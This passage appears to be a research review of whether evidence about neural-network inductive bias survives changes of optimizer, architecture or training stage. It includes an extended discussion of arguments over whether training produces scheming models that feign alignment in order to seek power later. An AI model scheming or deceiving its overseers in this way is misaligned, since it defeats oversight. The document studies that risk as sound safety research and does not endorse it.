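# How long inductive-bias evidence stays valid when optimizer, architecture or training stage changes

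## What inductive bias is and how safety arguments use it

Inductive bias is whatever makes training end at one kind of solution more often than another when both fit the training data. Every machine-learning method has an inductive bias, because a finite set of examples doesn't determine what a system should do with other inputs. Inductive bias matters to AI safety because developers mostly see how a model behaves in training and testing, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Some researchers argue from inductive bias that training will tend to produce dangerous models, and others that it will tend to produce safe ones. Both groups use evidence from particular training methods, which developers keep changing.

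### Why the data leave the answer open

For any set of labelled examples, countless functions reproduce every label but give different outputs for other inputs. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a learning method must therefore also determine which functions to consider and how to choose among those that fit equally well. A method that can only draw straight lines through a chart has what they call a restriction bias, while one that could draw any curve but usually draws a smooth one has a preference bias.

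Large neural networks are much closer to the any-curve method. They can represent so many functions that the classical guarantees, which work by limiting the class of functions, become vacuous. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes the resulting puzzle. Networks often have far more adjustable weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data, and most of those settings do badly on new data. Yet training tends to find settings that do well, even without a penalty for complexity. Researchers attribute much of this to implicit bias, the part of the inductive bias that comes from the optimization procedure rather than the training objective.

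### The parts of a training pipeline

Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone moved a little. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. In plain gradient descent the rule is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta \nabla L(\theta_{t-1})$$

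where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the same rule to a gradient computed on a small random batch of examples. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. (AdamW, its usual variant, also shrinks the weights slightly at every step.) Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once and evens out the update, so that a few strong directions in the matrix do not dominate it.

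A toy case shows why the choice matters. Suppose a model predicts a number as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and the correct output 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly. Gradient descent from zero moves the weights in proportion to the inputs and ends at (1, 2). This agrees with the general result Vardi reports for linear regression, where gradient descent with very small steps ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point. From the same start, Adam moves both weights by the same amount at every step and ends at (5/3, 5/3), another perfect fit. On the new input (1, 0), the model trained with gradient descent predicts 1 and the one trained with Adam predicts about 1.67, although they had the same data, loss and design and differed only in the optimizer.

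A network's architecture consists of its layers, their sizes and how they connect. It determines which functions the network can represent. It also affects which of those functions training reaches, because the same change to the weights alters the function differently in different architectures. Normalization layers, such as batch normalization, LayerNorm and RMSNorm, rescale the network's intermediate values. They can cancel a change in the size of the weights that feed them, which complicates any claim that training favours "small" weights.

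Developers also train language models in stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on example answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model then makes its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned reward. The reward may come from a model of human judgements, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check of the result, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, so an earlier stage is part of the inductive bias of a later one. For example, in *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning in which two policies earned equal reward, and traits they had instilled beforehand largely determined which policy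 the model learned.

### Where bias enters a safety case

A safety case lays out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system will be safe. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes an easy kind for misuse, in which tests show that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. This argument stops working as models become more capable. To argue that a capable model will not act against its overseers, a developer has to address what the model is disposed to do. A claim about inductive bias is one possible premise, though some researchers doubt that arguments about a model's alignment can support a safety case yet.

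Safety arguments can cite simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simple functions, as a reason for either hope or concern. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests that it might lead a pretrained model to correct errors in human feedback while fitting the data. If the model already has strong concepts relevant to the task, learning what the raters meant might be simpler than learning each of their mistakes. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that simplicity bias can also favour a shortcut that complies with the specification on most training inputs, because the shortcut can take fewer effective parameters than the intended objective. This can happen even when aligned behaviour is the unique best possible fit to the data.

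Neither conclusion follows from the word "simple". Classical theorems link the simplicity of a whole class of functions to success on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the newer accounts appeal instead to the simplicity of the single function that training found, and that no theorem connects this property to generalization. Experiments are needed to establish whether a given training method favours simple functions on a stated measure, and whether the simple function is also the safe one is a separate question.

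### Carlsmith's simplicity argument

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) is the most detailed treatment of how inductive bias might produce a dangerous model. Carlsmith defines a schemer as a model that understands how its developers are training it and performs well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware model of somewhat better than human ability, trained with pretraining and RLHF on varied, long tasks. That estimate rests on much more than simplicity, to which Carlsmith gives little independent weight.

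A model could also score well without scheming if its goal were exactly what its developers reward, or the reward itself for the task at hand, or if it had a wrong goal that coincided with the right one on all the training data. These goals are all closely tied to what training rewards, whereas a schemer could have any of a great many long-term goals, because each would give it a reason to behave well now and act on the goal later. The simplest goal in this much larger set is probably simpler than the simplest goal that would work for the other models, so if training favours simplicity, it may favour schemers.

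Carlsmith gives two accounts of how training might favour simplicity. In the first, simplicity helps only by raising reward, because a simpler goal takes up fewer parameters and the network can use the spare ones to perform better. In the second, simplicity is an extra selection pressure, so training favours the simpler of two models even when both earn the same reward. Only the second is an inductive bias in the strict sense. Carlsmith finds the first account more compelling but considers the second possible. In support of the second, Carlsmith cites experiments in which random weight settings mostly gave simple functions, and work suggesting that SGD behaves rather like random sampling among the settings that fit the training data.

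Whether old evidence still applies to a new training procedure depends on which of the two accounts is right. If spare parameters raise reward, they should do so under any optimizer that is good at raising reward. But an extra pressure is specific to a particular procedure, and a new procedure may not have it.

The claim that training favours simple models depends on what "simple" means. It can mean that a short program could do what the network does, though the program's length depends on the programming language. It can also mean that the network uses few parameters for the task, which is the measure Carlsmith prefers. If "simple" only means "likely before seeing the evidence", the claim is true by definition.

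Carlsmith also tries to estimate the advantage of a simpler goal, and finds it tiny. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters spends at most 1% of them on concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes up at most about a million parameters on average, a millionth of the model. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer must also understand honesty and reward in order to appear honest and get rewarded. It could save only on the parameters needed to turn a concept it already has into a goal. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to label each one, so at one parameter per bit the saving is around 50 parameters in a trillion. Carlsmith admits that these numbers are guesses based on a toy picture of how networks store goals. A schemer also has to do extra reasoning about when to comply and when to defect, and Carlsmith guesses that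 this disadvantage substantially outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

### The nearest goal that earns full reward

The arguments so far compare finished models and ignore how training reached them. Carlsmith's "nearest max-reward goal" argument covers cases where the outcome depends on the route training takes, which researchers call path dependence. In this argument, a model comes to understand its own training while its goals are still slightly off, so that pursuing them does not earn the maximum reward. It now knows enough to score well deliberately but has no motive to do so. Training could correct its goals bit by bit until they match the reward exactly, which may be slow, or change them into a long-term goal that makes scoring well a useful strategy. Because so many long-term goals would have this effect, one of them is probably close to the model's current goals. For example,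 a model that wants gold coins in the current task might only need to start wanting gold coins in general.

Carlsmith raises two main difficulties for the argument that scheming is likely because so many goals would lead to it. First, gradient-based training can't jump to a distant goal, even a high-reward one, because each small step towards it has to raise reward, and a partly formed scheming goal may earn no reward. Second, earlier training has already pushed the model towards what its developers reward, so the intended goal may also be close. For example, a model that wants round gold things when the reward is for gold coins is already very near the intended goal. Carlsmith considers the number of scheming goals a fairly strong reason for worry if the problem of small steps is set aside, but not a decisive one.

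The argument depends on what "near" means. Carlsmith explains it, roughly, as the direction in which reward rises most steeply. SGD follows that direction, apart from batch noise, whereas Adam and Muon rescale the gradient before each step. A goal that is near for one optimizer could therefore be farther away for another, and the argument alone isn't enough to determine the difference.

### The dispute over counting

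Both arguments rest on the claim that, among models that get high reward, schemers outnumber non-schemers. The strict counting argument concludes directly from this that SGD will probably select a schemer. Carlsmith does not accept this inference, because it assumes that every high-reward model is equally likely to be selected. Even a very large majority of schemers can also take few training steps to overcome. If scheming goals outnumbered the rest by 2¹⁰⁰ to one, and each step could halve the number of candidates, 100 extra steps would be enough. Carlsmith relies instead on a looser "hazy" version: there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so without a good account of why training would avoid them, the possibility deserves real weight.

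Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions by building a parallel argument with a false conclusion. In their example, a network is trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 worked problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions get all 992 right. Almost all of these functions fail on new problems, so by counting, the network should fail too. Yet networks trained on this task do generalize, even though networks can also represent bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly elsewhere. In one demonstration, SGD reached 98.5% accuracy on test data, while bad solutions nearby in weight space scored below 53%, where guessing would score 50%.

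They object that counting relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when there is no reason to favour one. This rule gives different results depending on how one divides up the possibilities. They also doubt that a network has a separate slot for a goal, which training could fill with any of many possible goals.

Carlsmith replied that the parallel shows less than it seems to. If Bob is in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we know nothing else, we would think it likely that he ate Chinese food on Saturday. Suppose we then learn that he went golfing the week before, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting venues would have given the wrong answer that time, but it is hard to see how his golfing bears on what he ate. Similarly, SGD's tendency to find functions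 that generalize is evidence against schemers only if those functions share some property that schemers lack. Good generalization is not enough by itself, because a schemer may pursue the same goal during training and afterwards. The obvious candidate is simplicity, which leads back to the simplicity argument, where the direction of the effect is doubtful and the quantities are tiny.

Carlsmith has the stronger logical case, because the addition example refutes a strict count but cannot show that schemers are unlikely. The two sides are closer on method than they sound, since a count has to weight the possibilities, and those weights are the inductive bias. Carlsmith granted that direct evidence about SGD's biases would quickly outweigh any count, and called this the more interesting inquiry. A commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay reached a similar view by a different argument. Under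 any sensible way of assigning probabilities, the commenter argued, simple specifications leave more details free to vary, so counting and simplicity describe the same thing.

Belrose and Pope offer some direct evidence. From this and their other arguments, they estimate that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. They write that deep networks act like collections of shallower ones, which would make it hard to implement the long chains of reasoning that scheming requires. They also argue that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to switch its behaviour on a subtle cue. They make both points very briefly, and both concern particular designs and training methods. The point about depth is already somewhat weaker, since developers now use reinforcement learning to make models write out long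 reasoning before they answer, and written reasoning does not have to fit inside one pass through the network.

A small experiment mentioned in the same discussion is more encouraging. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. When they moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes, the agent learned to seek it, even though many odder rules would also have fit those few episodes. However, this was a simple game-playing agent with no understanding of its own training, and scheming requires that understanding.

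The dispute is still open, and a May 2026 post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, sets out and examines the general form of the argument. Others ask how much each pressure contributes. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, predict a model's motivations from how far each motivation leads to behaviour that training rewards, and from a set of "implicit priors" that covers the rest. These priors conflict, since counting favours schemers over models that simply seek reward, while a pressure for speed favours the reward-seekers, which can skip a step of reasoning. Mallen and Shlegeris think habits from pretraining still shape current models a good deal but will probably matter less as developers do more reinforcement learning. If so, evidence about the balance of these pressures stays valid for only a limited time, even when the optimizer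 and architecture stay the same.

### What "SGD" stands for

Google DeepMind's estimate of the risk from deceptive alignment is also uncertain, partly because it depends on the model's inductive biases. Shah and colleagues define deceptive alignment as an AI system pursuing a long-term goal that it knows its developers do not want, and deliberately disempowering humans to achieve it. They list three ingredients: a flawed specification that rewards the wrong thing, which they call very common; the ability to plan, which they call very likely to arise as capabilities grow; and goal misgeneralization, where a model learns an unintended goal that fits the training data. They are least certain about the third. They write that the path from misgeneralization to undesirable long-term goals ranges from very unlikely to plausible, depending on "the model's inductive biases and deployment context".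 In April 2025 they had examples of goal misgeneralization, but none that had produced a long-term goal.

Carlsmith and Belrose and Pope all write "SGD" for the process that does the selecting. This is harmless as a loose name for gradient-based training, but it can mislead as a description of the evidence, because theorists who study implicit bias use the term literally. Soudry and colleagues (2017) note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the bias they prove is specific to gradient descent and that switching to a method such as Adam changes it. Gunasekar and colleagues (2018) add in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that changing a single setting of the same optimizer can also change the bias. Developers of frontier language models mostly use AdamW, and some have moved to Muon. They train in successive stages of pretraining, fine-tuning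 and reinforcement learning, on architectures with many normalization layers. A safety case that cites a preference found in a small classifier trained with SGD therefore needs a reason to expect the same preference in a model trained this way, and another reason each time the developer changes part of the process.

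## Finding which part of training a claimed bias depends on

A claim such as "training favours simple functions" leaves out most of what a reviewer needs to judge whether it still holds when the training setup changes. The reviewer has to know the measure of simplicity, the loss, the optimizer and its settings, the architecture, the data, the training stage, the network size and the number of runs. Finding out which of these the bias depends on is harder, and researchers still disagree about it.

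### Writing the claim with its conditions

The argument that training favours simple functions, and hence simple goals, has at least three steps. First, random settings of a network's weights have to give mostly simple functions. Second, training has to end at roughly the functions that random settings give. Third, a model that computes a simple function has to have a simple goal. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tested the first step in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, and Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the second in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. The table gives the conditions of one central experiment from each paper, and its last column describes the kind of model the whole argument is supposed to cover.

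| Condition | Random weights give mostly simple functions | SGD finds the functions that random weights give | A simple function means a simple goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured property | Lempel–Ziv complexity: how poorly the list of the network's outputs compresses | Which labels the network gives 100 test images | No direct measurement exists |
| Loss | None (no training) | Mean squared error | Text prediction, then imitation, then reward |
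| Optimizer and settings | None | SGD, batches of 32, step size 0.01 | Usually AdamW or Muon |
| Architecture | Two hidden layers of 40 units | Two hidden layers of 1,024 units | Language model with many normalization layers |
| Data | All 128 combinations of seven yes/no inputs | 10,000 handwritten digits, labelled odd or even | Text, example answers, the model's own attempts |
| Stage | Before training | Training from scratch until every training label is right | After reinforcement learning |
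| Scale | About 2,000 weights | About 1.9 million weights | Billions of weights or more |
| Number of runs | 100 million random settings | 1 million trained networks | None |

The gap in the last column exists because researchers have no agreed way to measure how complex a model's goal is. Without one, even larger experiments can't show whether simpler functions correspond to simpler goals.

Even joining the first two steps takes some care, because they use different complexity measures. Mingard and colleagues measured complexity as the share of inputs that lie close to another input with a different label, rather than as Lempel–Ziv complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several complexity measures and found that they broadly agree but differ in which regularities they capture.

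Which changes matter depends on what produces the bias. If the architecture produces it, because most weight settings give simple functions, the evidence should mostly still hold after replacing SGD with Adam, but a new activation function could invalidate it. If the optimizer produces it, the bias needs new tests when the optimizer changes, and perhaps when only the step size does. If the outcome depends on the path a particular run takes, reordering the data might change it.

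### The case for the architecture

A network's parameter–function map takes each setting of the weights to the function that the network then computes. Many settings give the same function, and some functions get far more settings than others. Valle Pérez and colleagues argued in 2018 that this imbalance is the fundamental reason why neural networks generalize. They started from a bound that earlier work had derived for a wide class of maps:

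$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

Here P(f) is the probability that randomly chosen weights give the function f. K̃(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, which is the length of the shortest program that produces f and cannot be computed exactly. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on the function. The highest probability a function can have falls exponentially as its complexity rises. If a were 1, ten extra bits of complexity would divide that maximum by 1,024.

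The bound applies only if the map from weights to functions has a short description and many weight settings give the same function. It describes the form any bias would take but doesn't prove that a particular map is biased, so Valle Pérez and colleagues had to look for bias by experiment.

One study used a small network with seven yes/no inputs, which allow 2¹²⁸ functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. Some functions came up repeatedly in ten billion random draws of the weights, which would almost certainly not happen if all functions were equally likely. The frequencies fitted a curve on which the most common function accounts for about 1% of draws, and the estimated range from most common to rarest was 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions all had low complexity. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made very little difference. But the network generalized badly when the function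 it had to learn was complex, so this bias helps only when the target function is simple.

In 2018 the step from random weights to trained ones rested on the assumption that SGD picks almost uniformly among the weight settings with no training errors. Mingard and colleagues, who included two of the same researchers, tested this assumption two years later. They trained a network a million times from fresh random weights, stopped each run once it had labelled all the training images correctly, and recorded its labels for 100 test images. They then estimated the labels they would have got from Bayesian sampling, which here means drawing weights at random and keeping only the settings that fit the training data.

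There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images as odd or even, but the same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the results from both SGD and random sampling. The 913 labellings that appeared in both samples made up 97.70% of SGD's results and 99.96% of those from random sampling. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Agreement was also good for Adam and other variants of SGD, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and for a recurrent network on film reviews. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the map from parameters to functions is the primary source of the bias, while the choice of optimizer and settings such as batch size have second-order effects.

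This comparison supports a safety case less than the percentages suggest. Guessing weights until they fit 10,000 images is not feasible, so the random sample came from a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that matches random networks exactly only when their layers are infinitely wide. The comparison also used only 100 ordinary test images, so it provides little evidence about unusual inputs. About 2.3% of SGD's runs ended at labellings that the random sample did not contain. Many of these labellings may have been too rare to appear in a million draws, but uncommon outcomes are the ones that matter for a claim about scheming.

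In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) found networks that fit their training data without using gradients. Their "guess and check" method draws all the weights at random and discards the network unless it labels every training example correctly. With very little training data, networks found this way did about as well on new examples as networks trained with SGD. Their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, describe the network as a LeNet, a small image classifier, with more than 10,000 weights. It was given between 2 and 32 training examples and had to distinguish two classes of handwritten digits (from MNIST) or small colour photographs (from CIFAR-10). The researchers proposed the "volume hypothesis", which holds that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up much more volume than those that don't.

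According to the slides, the researchers compared only networks with similar training loss, after rescaling the weights, and they acknowledged that SGD would otherwise have done much better.

The newest support for the architecture's side is a proof. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study networks of ReLU units, which pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero. They consider a network of width W and depth D whose weights someone draws uniformly from all the bounded settings that fit n training examples. Suppose that a smaller network, of width w and depth d, could also explain the data. Then, with high probability, the large network is wrong on at most a fraction of about

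$$\frac{wdWD}{n}$$

of new inputs, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The reason is that there are exponentially many ways to build the small network into the large one, and together they crowd out the settings that generalize badly.

As a rough example, if a small network of width 10 and depth 3 sits inside a large one of width 1,000 and depth 10, wdWD is 300,000. The bound then becomes useful with a few million examples, even though the large network has about 9 million weights and could fit far more complicated functions. Madhow and Wang call this random draw the "dumbest possible" learning rule, and nobody could use it to train a real network. They prove that a network can generalize without any help from the optimizer. Experiments are needed to find out whether real optimizers do help.

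### The optimizer's share

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the guess-and-check comparison and found that it had put SGD at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large make the network's outputs large, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network classifies the training examples correctly. The gradients then become tiny and SGD nearly stops, leaving a small margin between the training examples and the decision boundary.

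Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 LeNets with SGD and 2,000 with guess and check, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. From the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% on test images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. When the starting weights were scaled to the size of each layer, as is usual, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check's accuracy didn't change, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number doesn't change which class these networks choose. When Peleg and Hein ran SGD on networks that guess and check had found, nearly all of them improved, even though they already fit the training data perfectly.

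To find the source of an effect, Peleg and Hein changed the architecture and compared networks trained with SGD to networks drawn at random by guess and check. If both changed in the same way, they attributed the effect to the architecture, and if only the trained networks changed, they attributed it to SGD. Wider networks generalized better under SGD but not under guess and check. Deeper networks did worse under guess and check, and either worse or no better under SGD. By this test, the benefit of width comes from the optimizer and the harm from depth comes from the architecture. Evidence that a wider network has a better bias would therefore need renewing after a change of optimizer. Peleg and Hein could test only two-class problems with at most 32 training images, so they did not claim that depth is always harmful.

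Part of the disagreement came from the choice of measure. Chiang and colleagues compared networks of different widths at equal training loss, after dividing out the size of the weights, and wider random networks looked better on that measure. Peleg and Hein instead divided by how steeply a network's output can change with its input, and the trend reversed on the same networks.

Random sampling, or guess and check, can also be provably worse than gradient descent. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) shows this for matrix factorization, a simplified network that reconstructs a matrix from a limited number of measurements. As the network gets wider, guess and check gets worse until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the training data, while earlier theorems show that gradient descent does well on such problems. As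 the network gets deeper, guess and check improves until it is perfect.

The theorem on width covers activation functions that are antisymmetric about zero, which ReLU is not. The theorem on depth covers networks with no nonlinear activation, and its conclusion is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw in their small image classifiers. The optimizer's share evidently depends on the architecture, so a figure measured on one network is a poor guide to another.

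### How the amount of data changes the answer

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that the two sides had used very different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used a few dozen images at most. Yang and colleagues, who had recently found support for the volume hypothesis with a method from molecular physics, used much larger training sets.

Pakman and colleagues tested part of the range in between, with training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. Guessing weights at random would never succeed at this size, so they used a counting method, Wang–Landau sampling, on networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. The method flips a few weights at a time and favours moves towards combinations of training and test accuracy that it has rarely visited. The visit counts give an estimate of how many weight settings produce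 each combination, even when those settings are too rare to find by chance. Across three architectures and two image collections, SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

If that trend continued to the scale of language models, a reviewer could worry less about a new optimizer. But 600 images is far less data than a pretraining run uses, and Pakman and colleagues compared the methods by test accuracy. Two methods can be equally accurate on ordinary inputs and still tend to produce functions that differ on rare inputs, where a model might behave dangerously.

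A claimed bias can also depend on the number of passes over the data. Vyas et al. (2024), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, found that when a network sees each example only once, the noise from SGD's random batches has only computational benefits. Pretraining is often close to a single pass, whereas Peleg and Hein trained their networks for 60 passes over the images. A preference that comes from batch noise in a small classifier might therefore be missing in pretraining and reappear in fine-tuning, when developers often repeat a small dataset. Any statement of the claim should include the number of passes along with the optimizer settings.

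Evidence from language models is scarce. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the size of the region of weights around a trained network in which its behaviour does not change noticeably. For Pythia 31M, a very small language model, they put the chance of random initial weights landing in this region at one in 10 to the power of 360 million. Their comparison between networks is more useful. Networks that had overfitted the training data occupied smaller regions than those that generalized, as the volume hypothesis predicts.

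Scherlis and Belrose think it is probably false that training a real network amounts to Bayesian sampling. They favour a weaker claim, that the chance of training ending in a particular low-loss region is proportional to the region's size. They also suggest that Adam and similar optimizers partly reverse the architecture's preference for simple functions, because their steps are closer to steps in function space than in weight space. This is a proposed explanation for why such optimizers often generalize worse, though Mingard and colleagues had found only slight differences between optimizers on small tasks. If the explanation is right, changing the optimizer could weaken even a bias that comes from the architecture.

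### Path dependence

Arguments about volume treat training as a way of sampling from the functions that fit the data. This works best when path dependence is low, meaning that runs with different random seeds or slightly different settings end in much the same behaviour. One can then predict the outcome from a fixed preference, such as one for simplicity, without following the run. When path dependence is high, what a network learns first affects what it learns later. An early feature may reduce the loss so much that hardly any gradient is left to build a better one, so two runs can settle into different behaviours.

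When training is highly path-dependent, evidence from earlier models stays valid for less time. Changing the data order or the learning-rate schedule may make a different feature form first, and the old result then describes a training process the developer no longer uses. Small differences between two laboratories' versions of the same method could matter for the same reason.

Within a single run, however, high path dependence keeps evidence valid for longer. Properties that form early tend to persist, so a test halfway through training is informative about the finished model. With low path dependence, a late reorganization of the network could remove whatever the test found. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether the evidence comes from another run or from an earlier point in the same one. Path dependence may also differ between properties. For example, models from different runs could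 have very similar accuracy but handle unusual inputs differently.

### How long networks remember their starting weights

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) directly measured one kind of path dependence, which is how much a trained network still depends on the scale of its random starting weights. In most of their experiments, they trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer image classifier with batch normalization, on CIFAR-10. For each combination of optimizer and batch size, they tried 25 scales from 0.1 to 2.5, with ten random seeds at each. They measured memory as the gap in average test accuracy between the best and worst scales. The table shows this gap for several training recipes with batches of 128 images.

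| Training recipe | Gap in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SGD, step size 0.001, 300 passes | 26.5 |
| The same, 5,000 passes | About 26 |
| SGD, step size 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, step size 0.1 | 8.1 |
| SGD, step size 0.01, with a strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 |
| Adam, step size 0.001 | 4.3 |
| AdamW, step size 0.001 | 4.7 |
| Muon, step size 0.001 | 4.0 |
| Well-tuned SGD with momentum, a weight penalty and altered copies of the images | 0.0 |

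With the smallest steps, SGD fitted more than 99.5% of the training labels at every scale, but its test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Much longer training didn't remove this difference. The well-tuned recipe removed it completely and had the highest test accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

Das and colleagues explain the pattern with "clocks" that measure how much forgetting has built up over a run:

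$$T_{\text{SGD}}=\frac{1}{b}\sum_k \eta_k^2, \qquad T_{L_2}=\lambda\sum_k \eta_k, \qquad T_{\text{adapt}}=\sum_k \eta_k$$

In these formulas, η is the step size, b the batch size and λ the strength of the penalty on large weights. The first clock is for plain SGD, the second for SGD with the penalty, and the third for optimizers such as Adam. Forgetting is slow under plain SGD because its clock adds up squared step sizes, and the square of 0.001 is one millionth. For the small-step recipe in the table, the plain SGD clock reaches about 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000. By the same arithmetic, Adam's clock exceeds 90 within 300 passes. The formulas come from simple linear networks, and the researchers use them to organize the results but don't claim a theorem for networks like ResNet-9.

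Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity preference that matters in practice builds up during training rather than coming from the parameter–function map. This goes somewhat beyond what their experiment shows. Because of batch normalization, random weights should give nearly the same classifiers at every scale, so the 26.5-point gap must have arisen during training. That is good evidence that the optimizer's settings matter. But every recipe in the table used the same architecture, so they could all share a bias that comes from it.

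These results mean that recording only the optimizer's name is not enough for a reviewer. The largest and smallest gaps in the table both come from SGD. Switching from well-tuned SGD to AdamW might change this property less than cutting SGD's step size by a factor of ten.

The study covered only image classifiers and the scale of their starting weights. Das and colleagues list the pretraining and fine-tuning of language models among the most pressing extensions. Fine-tuning usually takes small steps, and far fewer of them than pretraining. If the starting point's influence faded on a similar schedule during fine-tuning, a short run would leave many of the pretrained model's tendencies in place, and a long run of reinforcement learning would leave fewer.

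## Changing the optimizer: what the theory proves

Theorists have proved that different optimizers can approach different solutions for linear classifiers and some simple networks, however long training continues. They often know exactly which solution each optimizer approaches. Language-model training violates most of the assumptions behind these proofs, so the proofs are more useful for identifying what might change with the optimizer than for predicting what a large model will end up doing.

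### Margins and norms

A linear classifier multiplies an input x by its weights w to get a score, w·x, and predicts +1 or −1 according to the score's sign. Doubling the weights doubles every score but changes no prediction, so a useful margin has to divide out the size of the weights:

$$\gamma(w)=\min_i \frac{y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here yᵢ is the correct label of training example i, and the minimum is reached at the example the classifier comes closest to getting wrong. ‖w‖ can be any norm. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the weight vector, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any weight. For a matrix of weights, the Frobenius norm is the L2 norm of all its entries, and the spectral norm is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The classifier with the largest margin under one norm often doesn't have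 the largest margin under another.

The original result concerns gradient descent on separable data, meaning data that some linear classifier gets entirely right. The usual logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵘ), where u is an example's score times its label, never quite reaches zero. Gradient descent therefore keeps enlarging the weights, and only their direction settles. Soudry and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that after t steps

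$$w(t)=\hat{w}\log t+\rho(t)$$

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector for which every u is at least 1, and ρ(t) grows too slowly to affect the final direction. The vector ŵ points in the direction with the largest L2 margin. This happens because the loss falls exponentially as u rises. The examples with the smallest u soon supply almost all of the gradient, and the weights become a combination of those examples alone. Neither the starting weights nor the step size affects the limit, provided the steps are small enough. The shape of the loss does matter, since a loss that falls only like a power of u does not lead to the largest margin.

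### One mechanism behind several optimizers

Steepest descent chooses, among all updates of size at most 1, the update D that reduces the loss fastest:

$$D=\arg\max_{\lVert D'\rVert\le 1}\langle -g,\,D'\rangle$$

Here g is the gradient, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The best D depends on the norm used to measure the update's size. Under the L2 norm, D points along the negative gradient, as in gradient descent. Under the L∞ norm, each weight can move by up to 1 independently, so the best D moves every weight by 1 in the direction opposite its gradient's sign, as in sign descent. Under the spectral norm, each singular value of the update can be as large as 1, so the best D sets them all to 1. If the gradient has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the update points along −UVᵀ, which is the idealized form of Muon without momentum.

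Adam isn't exactly a steepest-descent method, but with full batches its rescaling of each weight's gradient brings it close to sign descent.

The margin is measured in the same norm that limits the update. Each step adds at most one step size to the norm of the weights and raises the scores of the hardest examples as much as that limit allows. Over a long run, this maximizes the ratio of those scores to the norm, which is the margin. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* proves the general result for linear models and losses with an exponential tail. No equally simple rule holds for squared loss under general norms.

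*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proved that full-batch Adam approaches the largest L∞ margin when there are two classes. In *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data*, Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) extended this to any number of classes and proved that Muon approaches the largest spectral-norm margin.

### Two examples by hand

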